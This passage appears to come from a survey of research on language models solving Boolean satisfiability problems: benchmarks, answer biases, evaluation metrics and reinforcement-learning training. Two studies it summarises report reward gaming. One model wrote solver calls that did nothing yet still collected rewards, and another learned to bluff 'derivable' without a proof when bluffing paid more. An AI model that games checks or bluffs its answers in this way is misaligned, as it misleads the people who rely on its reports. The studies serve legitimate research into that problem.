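- **Full** allows all kinds of statements and is the broadest.
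- **Imply** uses only "if … then" and is also broad.
- **Or** asks whether a given statement occurs in a series of statements joined by "or". It is the narrowest.
- **Pigeonhole** asks whether some pigeons must share a hole when each may use only certain holes. It is fairly narrow and by far the deepest.

Tong and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on statements with proofs up to the median length in each group, then tested them on statements with longer proofs. Writing a proof generally helped on Full and Imply, especially in larger models, but answering directly worked better on Or and Pigeonhole. The largest gap was 50 percentage points, for a seven-billion-parameter model on Pigeonhole.

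The problems in the narrow groups can also be answered without the proofs that the models had to write. A model can decide whether p implies (q or (r or p)) by looking for p among the alternatives, whereas writing a proof requires choosing a side of each "or" and may require backtracking. For Pigeonhole, fast matching algorithms can determine whether every pigeon can have its own hole, even though the proofs can be exponentially long. The models' direct answers may have come from an easier method like these or from a statistical shortcut, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two.

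Many failures on the deep statements were proofs that the models never finished. Models that wrote proofs generally misclassified fewer statements, but not by enough to make up for the ones they left unanswered. The researchers also checked the written steps in Lean and found that some proofs with the right final answer were invalid.

To study the trade-off in a simpler setting, Tong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on separate chains of implications. The number of chains set the breadth, and their length set the depth. Given two symbols, the network had to classify whether the first implied the second. In the negative examples, the two symbols came from different chains, so the network never had to distinguish an implication from its reverse.

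One network directly answered whether two symbols were in the same chain. The other first listed every symbol in the second symbol's chain. After training on pairs that were close together, the direct network became less accurate on distant pairs as the number of chains grew, with accuracy falling roughly as one over the square of that number. The network that wrote the list stayed accurate because it could handle near and distant pairs the same way, by checking whether the first symbol appeared in the list.

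The direct network did better on longer chains. Doubling the width of its vectors let it learn chains about twice as long, while the same change let a network that had to write the list learn chains only about 1.4 times as long. The attention in these networks spread almost evenly over the text, so a single matching symbol had less influence as the list grew. This resembles the diffuse attention in Pan and colleagues' construction, although it may not explain why the larger models didn't finish their proofs.

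The models that wrote proofs learned from fixed examples produced by a search program. The results therefore apply less directly to models that develop their own written reasoning through reinforcement learning, which may reach the answer in fewer steps.

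## Testing large language models with satisfiability problems

Researchers can also give formulas to existing language models without training them on satisfiability. The models' training data probably includes descriptions of unit propagation and backtracking, so these tests measure whether the models can carry out such a method reliably.

### Accuracy across clause density

Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 in April 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning to write long working before it answers. The other four usually wrote much less.

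The 3-SAT formulas had at most 10 variables and 110 clauses, with densities from 1 to 11. The researchers presented them either as lists of numbers or as a restaurant problem, in which each variable is a dish and each clause is a diner. A diner is happy if the group orders a dish the diner likes or leaves out one the diner dislikes. For example, the clause (not a or c) becomes a diner who dislikes dish a and likes dish c. The model had to find an order that makes everyone happy or report that none exists.

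Apart from R1, the models did fairly well at low and high densities, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near the satisfiability threshold. Worked examples in the prompt made no difference there. R1 also did worse near the threshold, but it was more accurate on these hard formulas than the other models were on easy ones.

This dip looks like the easy-hard-easy pattern of SAT solvers, but a model could produce it without searching. At low density, a quick guess often satisfies every clause, and at high density, answering "no solution" is almost always right, but neither approach works well near the threshold.

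A second comparison gives better evidence that R1 was searching. For each satisfiable formula, Hazra and colleagues calculated the share of all possible assignments that satisfy it. Most models did better when this share was larger, as expected if they were partly guessing, but R1's accuracy hardly depended on it.

R1 was also nearly perfect on 2-SAT and on Horn formulas, in which each clause has at most one literal without a "not", as in SimpleLogic. The other models did worse on 2-SAT near its threshold of one clause per variable and showed no clear pattern on Horn formulas.

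All these problems were small, since ten variables have only 1,024 assignments. R1 could write up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning, while the others were limited to between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens in total. These limits probably don't explain the gap, because the other models wrote about the same amount whether the formula was short or long, while R1 wrote more as formulas grew.

### What R1's working looked like

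Hazra and colleagues also read some of the models' written reasoning. On one satisfiable formula with ten variables, R1 first looked for clauses with a single literal, then for variables that always had the same sign, and then counted how often each variable occurred. It guessed some values and worked out their consequences. When these required a variable to be both true and false, it went back and changed an earlier guess. GPT-4o went through the clauses in order, making each one true where it could, and never changed an earlier choice.

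Both models wrongly concluded that the formula was unsatisfiable. R1 made small mistakes, such as treating a variable as still set after backtracking to a point before it had a value. It also stopped before exploring the whole search tree, so its answer was a guess, like that of a local search that gives up.

R1's search was less systematic on the restaurant problems, and in one example it proposed an order for a problem that had no solution. The researchers conclude that R1 shows signs of having learned the underlying reasoning. Their examples suggest that it could produce the right steps and combine them, but not accurately enough, or for long enough, to carry out a complete procedure.

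### A bias towards "satisfiable"

Except for R1, the models in that study had trouble recognising unsatisfiable formulas. Zhang and colleagues, whose solver measurements near the threshold appear in the first section, found the same weakness in most of the 12 models they tested. Their results came out in July 2026, but many of the models were from 2025 or earlier. They generated 320 random 3-SAT formulas with 75 variables at each of five densities from 3.5 to 5.5. They asked each model whether the formula was satisfiable, for a satisfying assignment if one existed, and for the number of guesses it made and contradictions it reached.

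At a density of 3.5, every formula was satisfiable and most models scored close to 100%. At 5.0 and above, every formula was unsatisfiable and most models scored close to zero, because they answered "satisfiable" almost every time. Such a model's average score depends mainly on the share of satisfiable formulas in the test.

OpenAI's GPT-5 called fewer formulas satisfiable as density rose, but its answers changed much more gradually than the correct ones. OpenAI's older o1 answered "unsatisfiable" more readily than the rest and was wrong about some low-density formulas. The number of guesses the models reported did not peak near the threshold, so it was not a useful measure of how much a model had searched.

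The bias also makes it unlikely that most of these models were counting clauses, because that shortcut would have led them to correctly call the densest formulas unsatisfiable. Hazra and colleagues did see models give up on long formulas and call them unsatisfiable because they looked too complex, but on these larger formulas the opposite error was much more common.

In *The Tell-Tale Trace* (August 2026), Sourav and Balwani tested five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and suggested how the false answers arise. They accepted "satisfiable" only with a valid witness and counted unfinished answers separately from wrong ones. At difficulty levels where Llama 3 70B had mixed success, it solved 52.6% of the satisfiable formulas but only 15.9% of the unsatisfiable ones. On the unsatisfiable formulas, 80% of its completed answers were false claims of satisfiability.

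On such formulas, the models tended to propose an assignment and check it against the clauses. They seldom split the problem into cases and looked for a contradiction in each. With this approach, a single mistake in the checking can lead a model to report that an assignment satisfies the formula when it does not.

The researchers then told Llama to split the problem into cases, follow the consequences, look for contradictions, and answer "satisfiable" only after checking a complete assignment. Its accuracy on unsatisfiable formulas rose from 13.3% to 85.0%. This suggests the model could follow a more suitable method but did not use it unless told to. However, a prompt that only made the model more likely to answer "unsatisfiable" would also raise this figure.

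### Scoring both members of a matched pair

Zhang and colleagues tested models on matched pairs so that a biased answer would give no advantage. They began with unsatisfiable formulas that had densities between 3.5 and 4.0, below the threshold, so the low clause counts would wrongly suggest that the formulas were satisfiable. They then made each one satisfiable by flipping a literal. If that failed, they replaced a literal with another variable or deleted a clause.

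Their measure, the Accurate Differentiation Rate (ADR), is the share of pairs in which a model classifies both formulas correctly. For M pairs, let Aᵢ be 1 if the model is right about the satisfiable formula in pair i and 0 if it is wrong, and let Bᵢ be the same for the unsatisfiable formula. Then

ADR = (A₁B₁ + A₂B₂ + … + A_M B_M) / M.

A few simple cases show how it differs from accuracy:

| How the model answers | Accuracy | ADR |
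|---|---|---|
| Always "satisfiable" | 0.5 | 0 |
| Flips a fair coin for each formula | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Right on every satisfiable formula and 60% of unsatisfiable ones | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Right on every formula | 1 | 1 |

If a model answers "satisfiable" with probability p regardless of the formula, it gets both members of a pair right with probability p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when p = 0.5. In general, a model with accuracy a has an ADR between 2a − 1 and a.

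On 3-SAT formulas with 25 or more variables, every model except GPT-5 had an accuracy of around 0.5. Models without extended reasoning usually had an ADR below 0.2, which is no better than guessing. GPT-5 scored 0.79 at 25 variables. With 70 pairs, the statistical uncertainty in this score is about ten percentage points either way.

GPT-5 scored 0.35 at 50 variables, but only about 20% of its runs finished before the time limit. If unfinished runs had counted as wrong, the score could not have been above about 0.2, so the 0.35 must cover only pairs for which the researchers had both answers. With the usual 70 pairs, at most about 14 would have had both, and five successes out of 14 would give 0.36. A score based on so few pairs is compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 61%. The formulas on which GPT-5 finished may also have been easier than the rest. The result shows that GPT-5 could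 rarely solve such formulas within the time allowed, but it is weak evidence of how accurate its reasoning would be with more time.

ADR also needs careful interpretation when it is lower than accuracy. The researchers tested GPT-5 on pairs of graph-colouring problems of size 30 and found an accuracy of 0.77 but an ADR of 0.60. They take this as a sign that accuracy overstates reasoning ability. But GPT-5 was right on about 76% of the satisfiable problems and 78% of the unsatisfiable ones. If its errors were unrelated, it would get both problems right in about 59% of pairs (0.76 × 0.78). An ADR of 0.60 is therefore what one would expect from an unbiased model that is right about three-quarters of the time. ADR is most informative when it reveals a bias, as it does for models that nearly always answer "satisfiable".

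### The same test on 2-SAT and on translated problems

Zhang and colleagues used the same method on 2-SAT, with 70 pairs at each size. GPT-5's ADR stayed high up to 50 variables, the largest size they tested. DeepSeek's reasoning model did well on small formulas but became less reliable at 25 variables. Claude Opus 4 failed on nearly all pairs with more than ten variables, again because it called most of them satisfiable.

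GPT-5's success on 2-SAT with 50 variables shows that the number of variables does not explain its failure on 3-SAT. The need to search is a likely reason, but the length of the formulas may also matter. The 3-SAT formulas with 50 variables had 175 to 200 clauses, whereas a 2-SAT formula with as many variables can be unsatisfiable with far fewer.

The researchers also translated their 3-SAT pairs into vertex cover, the problem of finding k nodes in a graph that touch every edge. A translated problem has a solution exactly when the original formula is satisfiable. Across all models, the answers to the two versions matched 75.3% of the time. When they differed, the answer to the original formula was correct in 73% of cases.

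The models could reach that level of agreement without reasoning in the same way about both versions. Two unrelated sets of answers would agree about 75% of the time if each were 85% "yes" and 15% "no". The results for GPT-5, which was less biased, suggest that the form of the problem matters a great deal. With formulas of 25 variables, its ADR was 0.79 on the original version but only about 0.27 on vertex cover.

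Part of this drop may come from the size of the translated problem. The standard translation uses two nodes for each variable and three for each clause, so a formula with 25 variables and 90 clauses becomes a graph with 320 nodes. A second translation turns the formula into a problem about packing objects into a three-dimensional space. The answers to the original and packing versions matched 80.2% of the time, and when they differed, the two answers were right about equally often.

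### Contradictions and witnesses in 2-SAT

Random formulas do not show which part of a problem a model finds difficult. In February 2026, Es-sebbani and colleagues published tests on 2-SAT formulas that they built in five ways:

- **Contradiction cycles** are unsatisfiable because a chain of implications leads from a literal to its negation and back.
- **Equivalence formulas** force each of many variables to be equal or opposite to one of a few free variables.
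- **Backbone formulas** fix the values of some variables, while the rest appear in clauses whose literals all have the same sign.
- **MonoBridge formulas** have one group of variables that appear without "not" and another that appear with it. A single clause, the bridge, connects the two groups.
- **Repeated formulas** contain the same set of clauses twice, with different variable names in the second copy.

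They tested seven models with 14 to 120 billion parameters. For each setting, they generated ten formulas and phrased each one in six ways, which gave 60 prompts. The phrasings described, for example, people joining a red or a blue team, or doors that were open or closed.

The table shows results for five of the models on contradiction cycles. The last two columns show how often each model failed to give the right answer and how often it wrongly answered "satisfiable", averaged over seven sizes from 5 to 100 clauses.

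| Model | Right, 5 clauses (%) | Right, 20 clauses (%) | Right, 50 clauses (%) | Right, 100 clauses (%) | All errors (%) | Answered "satisfiable" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100.0 | 96.7 | 81.7 | 76.7 | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.7 | 93.3 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 83.3 | 41.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 60.7 | 33.3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95.0 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.9 | 20.2 |
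| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 18.3 | 11.7 | 20.0 | 88.6 | 88.3 |

The researchers counted unfinished and unreadable answers as errors, and comparing the last two columns shows how much this matters. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrongly answered "satisfiable" in only 20.2% of cases, so most of its errors were unfinished or unreadable answers. It was limited to 16,384 tokens, half as many as GPT-OSS-120B. Its score of zero on long cycles is therefore poor evidence about its ability to reason.

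The objection does not apply to GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. None of its answers reached the length limit, and the two columns match exactly. It fell from 91.7% to 40% because it falsely claimed that the formula was satisfiable.

At 75 clauses, the models also did worse when the two halves of the cycle were about equal in length than when one was much longer. The researchers had expected lopsided cycles to be hardest because one half is very long. They suggest that these cycles are easier because the short half gives the model a quick place to start.

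The effect was statistically significant only in a test at 75 clauses that included the most extreme cycles. It was not significant across all sizes with less extreme cycles. In the most extreme cycles, one half is a single arrow from a literal to its own negation, which directly forces the literal to be false. This makes the formula easier to start on, which may explain why the effect was significant only when the test included such cycles.

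The equivalence, backbone and MonoBridge formulas are always satisfiable, so a model can get the yes-or-no answer right just by being biased toward "satisfiable". The researchers therefore also asked for witnesses, which are assignments that satisfy the formula. On MonoBridge formulas with 100 clauses, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.3 both answered "satisfiable" every time, but GPT-OSS-120B gave a valid witness in only 53.3% of cases, and only 1.7% of Llama 3.3's witnesses were valid.

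These formulas are easy to solve. Making every variable in the first group true and every variable in the second group false satisfies all the clauses except the bridge. Changing one variable in the second group to true then satisfies the bridge without breaking any other clause. GPT-OSS-120B evidently did not apply this method reliably.

However, a witness is a strict test because one wrong value can invalidate it. A MonoBridge formula with 100 clauses can have about 100 variables. If every wrong value invalidated the witness, an error rate of 0.6% per variable would reduce the success rate to about 53%. The sample is also small, because there are only ten formulas and the six phrasings of each are not independent tests.

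Errors of this size do not explain the results on equivalence formulas as easily. With 50 clauses, 25 variables must each equal a free variable or its negation. GPT-OSS-120B again answered "satisfiable" every time, but it found a valid witness in only 8.3% of cases. If each of the 25 variables had the same chance of being wrong, that chance would have to be about 9% to produce this success rate.

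### Changing the presentation of a formula

Es-sebbani and colleagues found that shuffling the clauses, which never affects satisfiability, changed the models' accuracy on all four kinds of formula in this test. The effect was weakest on contradiction cycles. On equivalence formulas, shuffling improved accuracy, perhaps because it broke up groups of related clauses that had led the models to settle on a wrong pattern too early.

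Adding clauses about unrelated variables made the satisfiable formulas harder but had no significant effect on contradiction cycles. The models also did not benefit from repetition. A backbone formula made of 50 clauses and a copy of them with renamed variables was about as hard as one with 100 different clauses, although a model could have solved the first half and reused its values for the second.

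The six fixed phrasings gave similar results, whether a problem was about doors or teams. Accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points when the researchers had a language model rewrite each clause as a short paragraph in a detective, heist or spy story. Detective stories were the hardest. The models could recover the clauses when prompted to, which suggests that they often failed to extract the logic before trying to solve the problem.

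Some of the stories may also have changed the problem. The researchers used a language model to check that each paragraph still expressed the original clause. It accepted 95.4% of the clauses on the first attempt, and 3.3% were replaced with fixed sentences after repeated failures. But if the check missed errors in 1% of the clauses, about 40% of stories with 50 clauses would contain at least one wrong clause.

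*Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, July 2026) found a much larger effect from renaming. The test used five pigeonhole formulas, which state that a number of pigeons can each have their own hole with one fewer hole than pigeons. Verma made 15 new versions of each formula by renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses and literals. Llama 3.3 correctly called all five original formulas unsatisfiable but was right on only 6.7% of the new versions.

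The standard form of the pigeonhole formulas is common in textbooks and solver collections, so Llama 3.3 may have recognised it. To test this, Verma made satisfiable formulas that resembled them. Llama 3.3 wrongly called 18.8% of these unsatisfiable, compared with 2.1% of random satisfiable formulas of the same size and density. This suggests that the formulas' appearance influenced Llama 3.3's answers, though the model did not call every formula with a pigeonhole pattern unsatisfiable. Llama 4 got all five original formulas wrong and 6.7% of the new versions right, so not all models show this kind of recognition.

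### Formulas that are hard for solvers

If language models searched as solvers do, they should have more trouble with formulas that require more search. In random formulas, solver difficulty changes with clause density, so it is hard to tell which one affects a model. Verma separated the two with parity formulas similar to those graph networks fail on. Each variable is an edge of a graph, and the formula specifies whether the number of true edges at each node must be even or odd. Verma chose these parities so that, by a similar parity argument, every formula was unsatisfiable.

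The contradiction has a short proof when the graph is shaped like a ladder, but when the graph is well connected throughout, any proof built by combining clauses, as clause learning does, grows exponentially with the size of the graph. The two kinds of formula have almost the same density. At about 60 variables, the solver Glucose reached a median of 5,550 contradictions on the well-connected graphs and 117 on the ladders.

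The table shows how often three models correctly called such formulas unsatisfiable. The last column gives their results on random unsatisfiable formulas with a density of about 6, which are even easier for Glucose than the ladders.

| Model | Well-connected graphs (%) | Ladders (%) | Dense random formulas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18 | 38 | 27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53 | 22 | 0 |
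| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 47 | 2 |

Two models did better on the ladders and one did much worse, so difficulty for the solver did not predict difficulty for the models. Density did not predict it either. Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3 nearly always failed on the random formulas, and Llama 3.3 got only 27% right, although these formulas have so many clauses that counting them would have given the right answer.

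The comparison is less decisive than the solver's figures at 60 variables suggest. Verma tested the models on formulas with 12 to 30 variables, where Glucose ran into only about three and a half times as many contradictions on the well-connected graphs. All the formulas in the table are unsatisfiable, so a model's score also depends on how readily it answers "unsatisfiable". These models also don't normally write long reasoning, so they may not have searched at all.

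Nemotron 3 Ultra, which does write long reasoning, also had trouble with the dense random formulas. In all 28 cases where it gave a readable answer, it had used up its limit of 16,384 tokens, and its accuracy was only 3.6%. It got every satisfiable formula in the comparison set right. Verma left GPT-OSS-120B out of the main results because it gave no readable answer for 77.8% of the formulas. In the tests by Es-sebbani and colleagues, the same model never ran out of tokens. The two studies used different formulas and prompts, so a model's score in one does not reliably predict its score in the other.

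### Scores of newer models

To build the *SATBench* benchmark, Wei, Wu and colleagues generated SAT formulas and had language models turn them into story puzzles with lists of conditions. Formulas with more clauses make harder puzzles. In May 2025, they reported that the benchmark exposed fundamental limits in language models' ability to search for a solution.

Newer models do much better. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, October 2026) reports results on 525 of the puzzles. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, released in mid-2026, answered 93.0% correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 92.0%. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025, scored 56.0%. The models only had to say whether each puzzle had a solution, so Haiku's score is not far above guessing.

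Sun and Meel also used 1,901 puzzles from another collection, Enigmata, which require an actual solution. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 72.5% on these and GPT-5.6 Luna 70.9%. The lower scores don't show how often the models' correct answers on SATBench were guesses, because Enigmata contains quite different tasks, such as Sudoku and sliding-tile puzzles.

Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, scored 14.1% on SATBench, well below what guessing would score. Answer format affected this score far more than logic did, because the researchers' program could read fewer than 20% of the answers. After training to write code that calls a SAT solver or similar program, the model scored 97.2%, higher than either of the large models.

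Access to a solver changes what the test measures. Hazra and colleagues had already found in 2025 that GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, reached almost 100% at every density when it only had to translate the restaurant problems into formulas for the solver MiniSat, which did all the searching. Because the problems followed a fixed template, a simple program could have done the translation too.

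## Training language models on satisfiability and whether it transfers

A program that scores a language model's answers to SAT problems can also help train the model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each one, and training makes answers like the correct ones more likely. Unlike training on a solver's steps, this method needs no worked solutions. Researchers hope that training on SAT problems will also improve a model's reasoning in areas such as mathematics.

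### How a check becomes a reward

Most of the experiments below use the GRPO algorithm or a close variant. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often eight. The algorithm subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 each, while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, so correct answers get +0.75 and wrong ones get −0.25.

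If all eight answers are wrong, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) found that GRPO could break down for this reason on hard deduction problems. They stabilised it by adding a correct derivation to each group.

SAT suits this kind of training for the same reasons that it is a useful test. In particular, researchers can adjust the difficulty so that the model solves some formulas but not all.

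### Rewards that a guess can earn

With a yes-or-no reward, training reinforces whatever reasoning came before a lucky guess. Sun and Meel tried to discourage guessing when they trained models to call SAT solvers. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer earned slightly less than −1, so a blind guess scored slightly below 0 on average.

The penalty was not enough by itself. Without a warm-up on worked examples, the nine-billion-parameter model reached only 54.9% on yes-or-no puzzles, compared with 97.2% with it. The full reward also checked whether the formula the model gave the solver was equivalent to the original. Without this check, the model sometimes wrote a program that only loaded the solver and printed a message. It still answered 91.2% of the puzzles correctly, but only 80.6% of its formulas were equivalent, so at least a tenth of its answers were right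 without a faithful translation.

When a model is rewarded only for giving a satisfying assignment, guessing is useless on large formulas but can still work on very small ones. For example, a random assignment satisfies a formula of five random three-literal clauses about 51% of the time.

A witness reward also leaves out unsatisfiable formulas. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a problem where both answers can have a certificate. Their model received facts and rules like those in SimpleLogic and had to decide whether a goal followed from them. It could support "derivable" with a proof and "underivable" with a list of everything that follows. When only valid certificates earned a reward, the model recognised 90% to 99.5% of underivable goals.

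The researchers then also gave a reward of b for answering "derivable" without a valid proof. If a valid list receives a reward of r and the model's lists are valid with probability p, an honest attempt on an underivable goal receives pr on average, while a bluff always receives b. One of their models started with p = 0.77, so with r = 1, bluffing had the higher average reward once b exceeded 0.77. Runs that started with pr well below b ended with the model bluffing almost every time, and no run that started with pr above b did.

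Rewarding certificates for both answers is less practical in 3-SAT, where proofs of unsatisfiability can be very long. But training on witnesses alone may not teach a model to recognise when none exists. *LogicSkills* (2026) trained a small Llama model to translate sentences into logic and to construct countermodels (situations where an argument's premises are true but its conclusion is false). Its success rate on countermodels rose from 0% to 23%, but it became no better at judging which conclusions were valid. The model learned by imitation, so reinforcement learning might give a different result.

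### SATQuest: larger formulas but not new formats

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SATQuest*, built a program that generates five kinds of problem from matched pairs of formulas. Three are familiar: deciding whether a formula is satisfiable, finding a witness, and MaxSAT. The other two concern unsatisfiable formulas such as the running example:

- **Minimal correction:** remove just enough clauses to make the formula satisfiable. Removing any one clause of the running example is enough.
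- **Minimal contradiction:** find an unsatisfiable set of clauses that becomes satisfiable if any clause is removed. In the running example, this is all four clauses.

Each problem comes in four formats. One uses mathematical notation, and another uses DIMACS, the numeric format that solvers read, in which (not a or c) becomes "-1 3 0". The other two are stories about friends and cookies. One describes what makes each friend happy, and the other describes what makes each friend unhappy, which turns every "or" into "and".

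The benchmark has 140 pairs of formulas with 3 to 16 variables. Among models available in early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 56%, DeepSeek-R1 42%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct less than 10%. Finding minimal corrections and contradictions was hardest. Mathematical notation was the easiest format, and DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the search problem fell by 9% when the same formulas were written in DIMACS.

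Zhao and colleagues then used GRPO to train three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on formulas with 3 to 8 variables. One copy searched for witnesses in mathematical notation, one searched for them in the happy-friend story, and one solved MaxSAT in mathematical notation. The two copies trained on mathematical notation wrote longer answers and improved on their own tasks, including on formulas larger than any in training. Training on the story was less effective, probably because the original model was poor at that format.

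Training on MaxSAT also improved performance at finding witnesses, but the reverse was not true. This makes sense because a method that finds the best assignment for any formula will find a witness whenever one exists.

Training on witnesses in mathematical notation brought little improvement on DIMACS or stories, although the underlying problem was the same. On DIMACS, the trained model often wrote long, flawed reasoning. It may have learned a useful search method but misread the clauses. Asking it to rewrite the formula in mathematical notation before solving it would help show whether the errors come from the search or from reading the clauses. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that training on formal data-structure problems brought only modest gains on natural-language versions.

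### SATURN: from easy formulas to mathematics

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SATURN*, tested whether training on SAT also improves mathematics and programming. They used only satisfiable formulas and rewarded only complete witnesses. To order the formulas by difficulty, they used this estimate, for k variables and l clauses of n literals each:

D = log₂ k + 2 log₂ l − n + k/n

Doubling the number of clauses adds 2 to the difficulty estimate, D. Random formulas are hardest for solvers near the satisfiability threshold, but D has no peak there. This is reasonable here because every formula is satisfiable, and extra clauses generally leave fewer satisfying assignments to find. In tests on two models, D explained about 70% of the variation in success.

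Training alternated between tests and practice. If the model solved enough new formulas at the current difficulty, it moved to a harder level. Otherwise it practised on more formulas at the same level. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters for two rounds. These models had already learned to write long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's answers. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded on new formulas with five variables and three literals per clause. The column for random assignments gives (7/8)^l, which slightly understates their success rate because all the formulas are satisfiable.

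| Model | Clauses | Random assignment (%) | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 5 | 51 | 36.7 | 70.3 |
| 1.5B | 8 | 34 | 20.3 | 47.0 |
| 7B | 13 | 18 | 53.9 | 89.5 |
| 7B | 15 | 13 | 39.3 | 85.4 |

The smaller model started worse than random guessing, perhaps because many of its answers were unfinished or in the wrong format. Some of its gain may come from learning to finish and format its answers. The larger model started well above chance, so its improvement is better evidence of progress on the problem itself. On ten harder levels not included in training, the chance of success within three attempts rose from 10.1% to 24.2% for the smaller model and from 36.1% to 64.2% for the larger.

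The gains outside SAT were smaller. AIME, AMC and MATH-500 test mathematics, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Benchmark | 1.5B before (%) | 1.5B after (%) | 7B before (%) | 7B after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024–25 | 21.6 | 28.3 | 50.0 | 48.3 |
| AMC 2022–23 | 65.1 | 73.5 | 80.7 | 85.5 |
| MATH-500 | 83.6 | 84.6 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30.3 | 37.4 | 49.0 | 50.5 |
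| LiveCodeBench | 16.4 | 17.4 | 35.4 | 37.7 |
| Average | 43.4 | 48.2 | 61.7 | 63.4 |

AIME has only 60 problems over these two years, so the smaller model gained four correct answers and the larger model lost one. A third round of training lowered the smaller model's average to 46.9% and raised the larger model's to 64.8%.

Liu and colleagues also trained the smaller model to imitate worked solutions to 1,000 hard mathematics problems, which raised its average to only 44.9%. Both the problems and the training method differed from those in the SAT training, so this result doesn't show that SAT problems are better to train on. A comparison with Logic-RL is more informative because it also uses reinforcement learning, on puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. Both methods started from the same Qwen model, which averaged 32.5%. Training on 1,000 SAT formulas raised the average to 36.2%, while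 training on 5,000 of the Logic-RL puzzles raised it to 33.3%.

### Better controls in 2026

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to pick, from several conclusions, the only one that follows from given facts and rules. The simplest version of the task uses only "if … then" rules, and the others add "and", "not", "or" and "for all" in turn. The number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as a power of proof depth. Doubling the depth required about twice as many steps in the simplest logic and six times as many in the richest.

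Training on the richest logic raised the average score on eight mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks by up to 10.66 percentage points. With the same number of training steps, richer logic generally helped more, and the gains from simpler logic soon levelled off. Practice at answering in the required format would not explain this difference, but richer problems may have helped by encouraging longer answers.

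In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on four kinds of grid puzzle and no mathematics problems. They first trained it to imitate correct solutions from a DeepSeek model, then used reinforcement learning. They tested it on 100 very hard mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. The table also shows a version that received a bonus for correct solutions it would have been unlikely to write before reinforcement learning.

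| Stage | Correct on one attempt (%) | Correct at least once in 32 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5 | 16 |
| After imitation | 2.7 | 23 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.8 | 29 |
| After reinforcement learning with the bonus | 3.2 | 36 |

Training on the puzzles therefore improved the model's performance in mathematics without supplying new mathematical knowledge, but the puzzles themselves may not have caused the gain. On the easier AIME 2025 problems, imitating DeepSeek's solutions raised single-attempt accuracy from 9.4% to 27.0%, and ordinary reinforcement learning added only 2.6 points. The model may have learned general habits of long reasoning from those solutions. Training another copy of the model on DeepSeek's solutions to unrelated tasks would show whether the puzzles mattered.

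The benefit of the bonus is also uncertain. Training with it succeeded on 16 problems where ordinary reinforcement learning failed, but failed on 9 where ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time.

Transfer also depends on what a model learns to delegate to tools. Sun and Meel's model, trained to use solvers, improved from 33.9% to 59.9% on a varied set of puzzles, but only from 86.7% to 88.3% on AIME 2025. A model trained to use programming tools, without being steered towards solvers, scored 47.9% on the same puzzles, so general tool use could account for about half of the gain on the puzzles.

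### A new procedure, better checking or existing abilities

A model might improve because it has learned a new procedure, checks its work longer and more carefully, or makes better use of abilities it already had.

Training with random rewards can reveal gains that come from existing abilities, because the rewards contain no information about which answers are right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes experiments in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Some of Qwen's gain may reflect memorised problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could complete 54.6% of the problems, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. On a benchmark without leaked problems, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found only a marginal gain, and it came on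 the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

This matters for SATURN because its two main models are derived from Qwen's mathematics models, and one of its benchmarks is MATH-500. Repeating the training on the same formulas with random rewards would show how much of the transfer depended on solving them correctly.

If the original model can already solve a problem occasionally, training may only make it more reliable, which can be tested by giving the original model repeated attempts. Before training, SATURN's larger model found a satisfying assignment within ten attempts for 99.3% of the 13-clause formulas, so improved reliability could explain its gain there. Maniparambil and colleagues interpret their gains over 32 attempts as an ability to solve new problems, but improved reliability could also produce such gains. A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts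 has a 28% chance of solving it within 32, and raising the rate to 3% increases that chance to 62%. Ruling out existing ability would require far more attempts with the original model.

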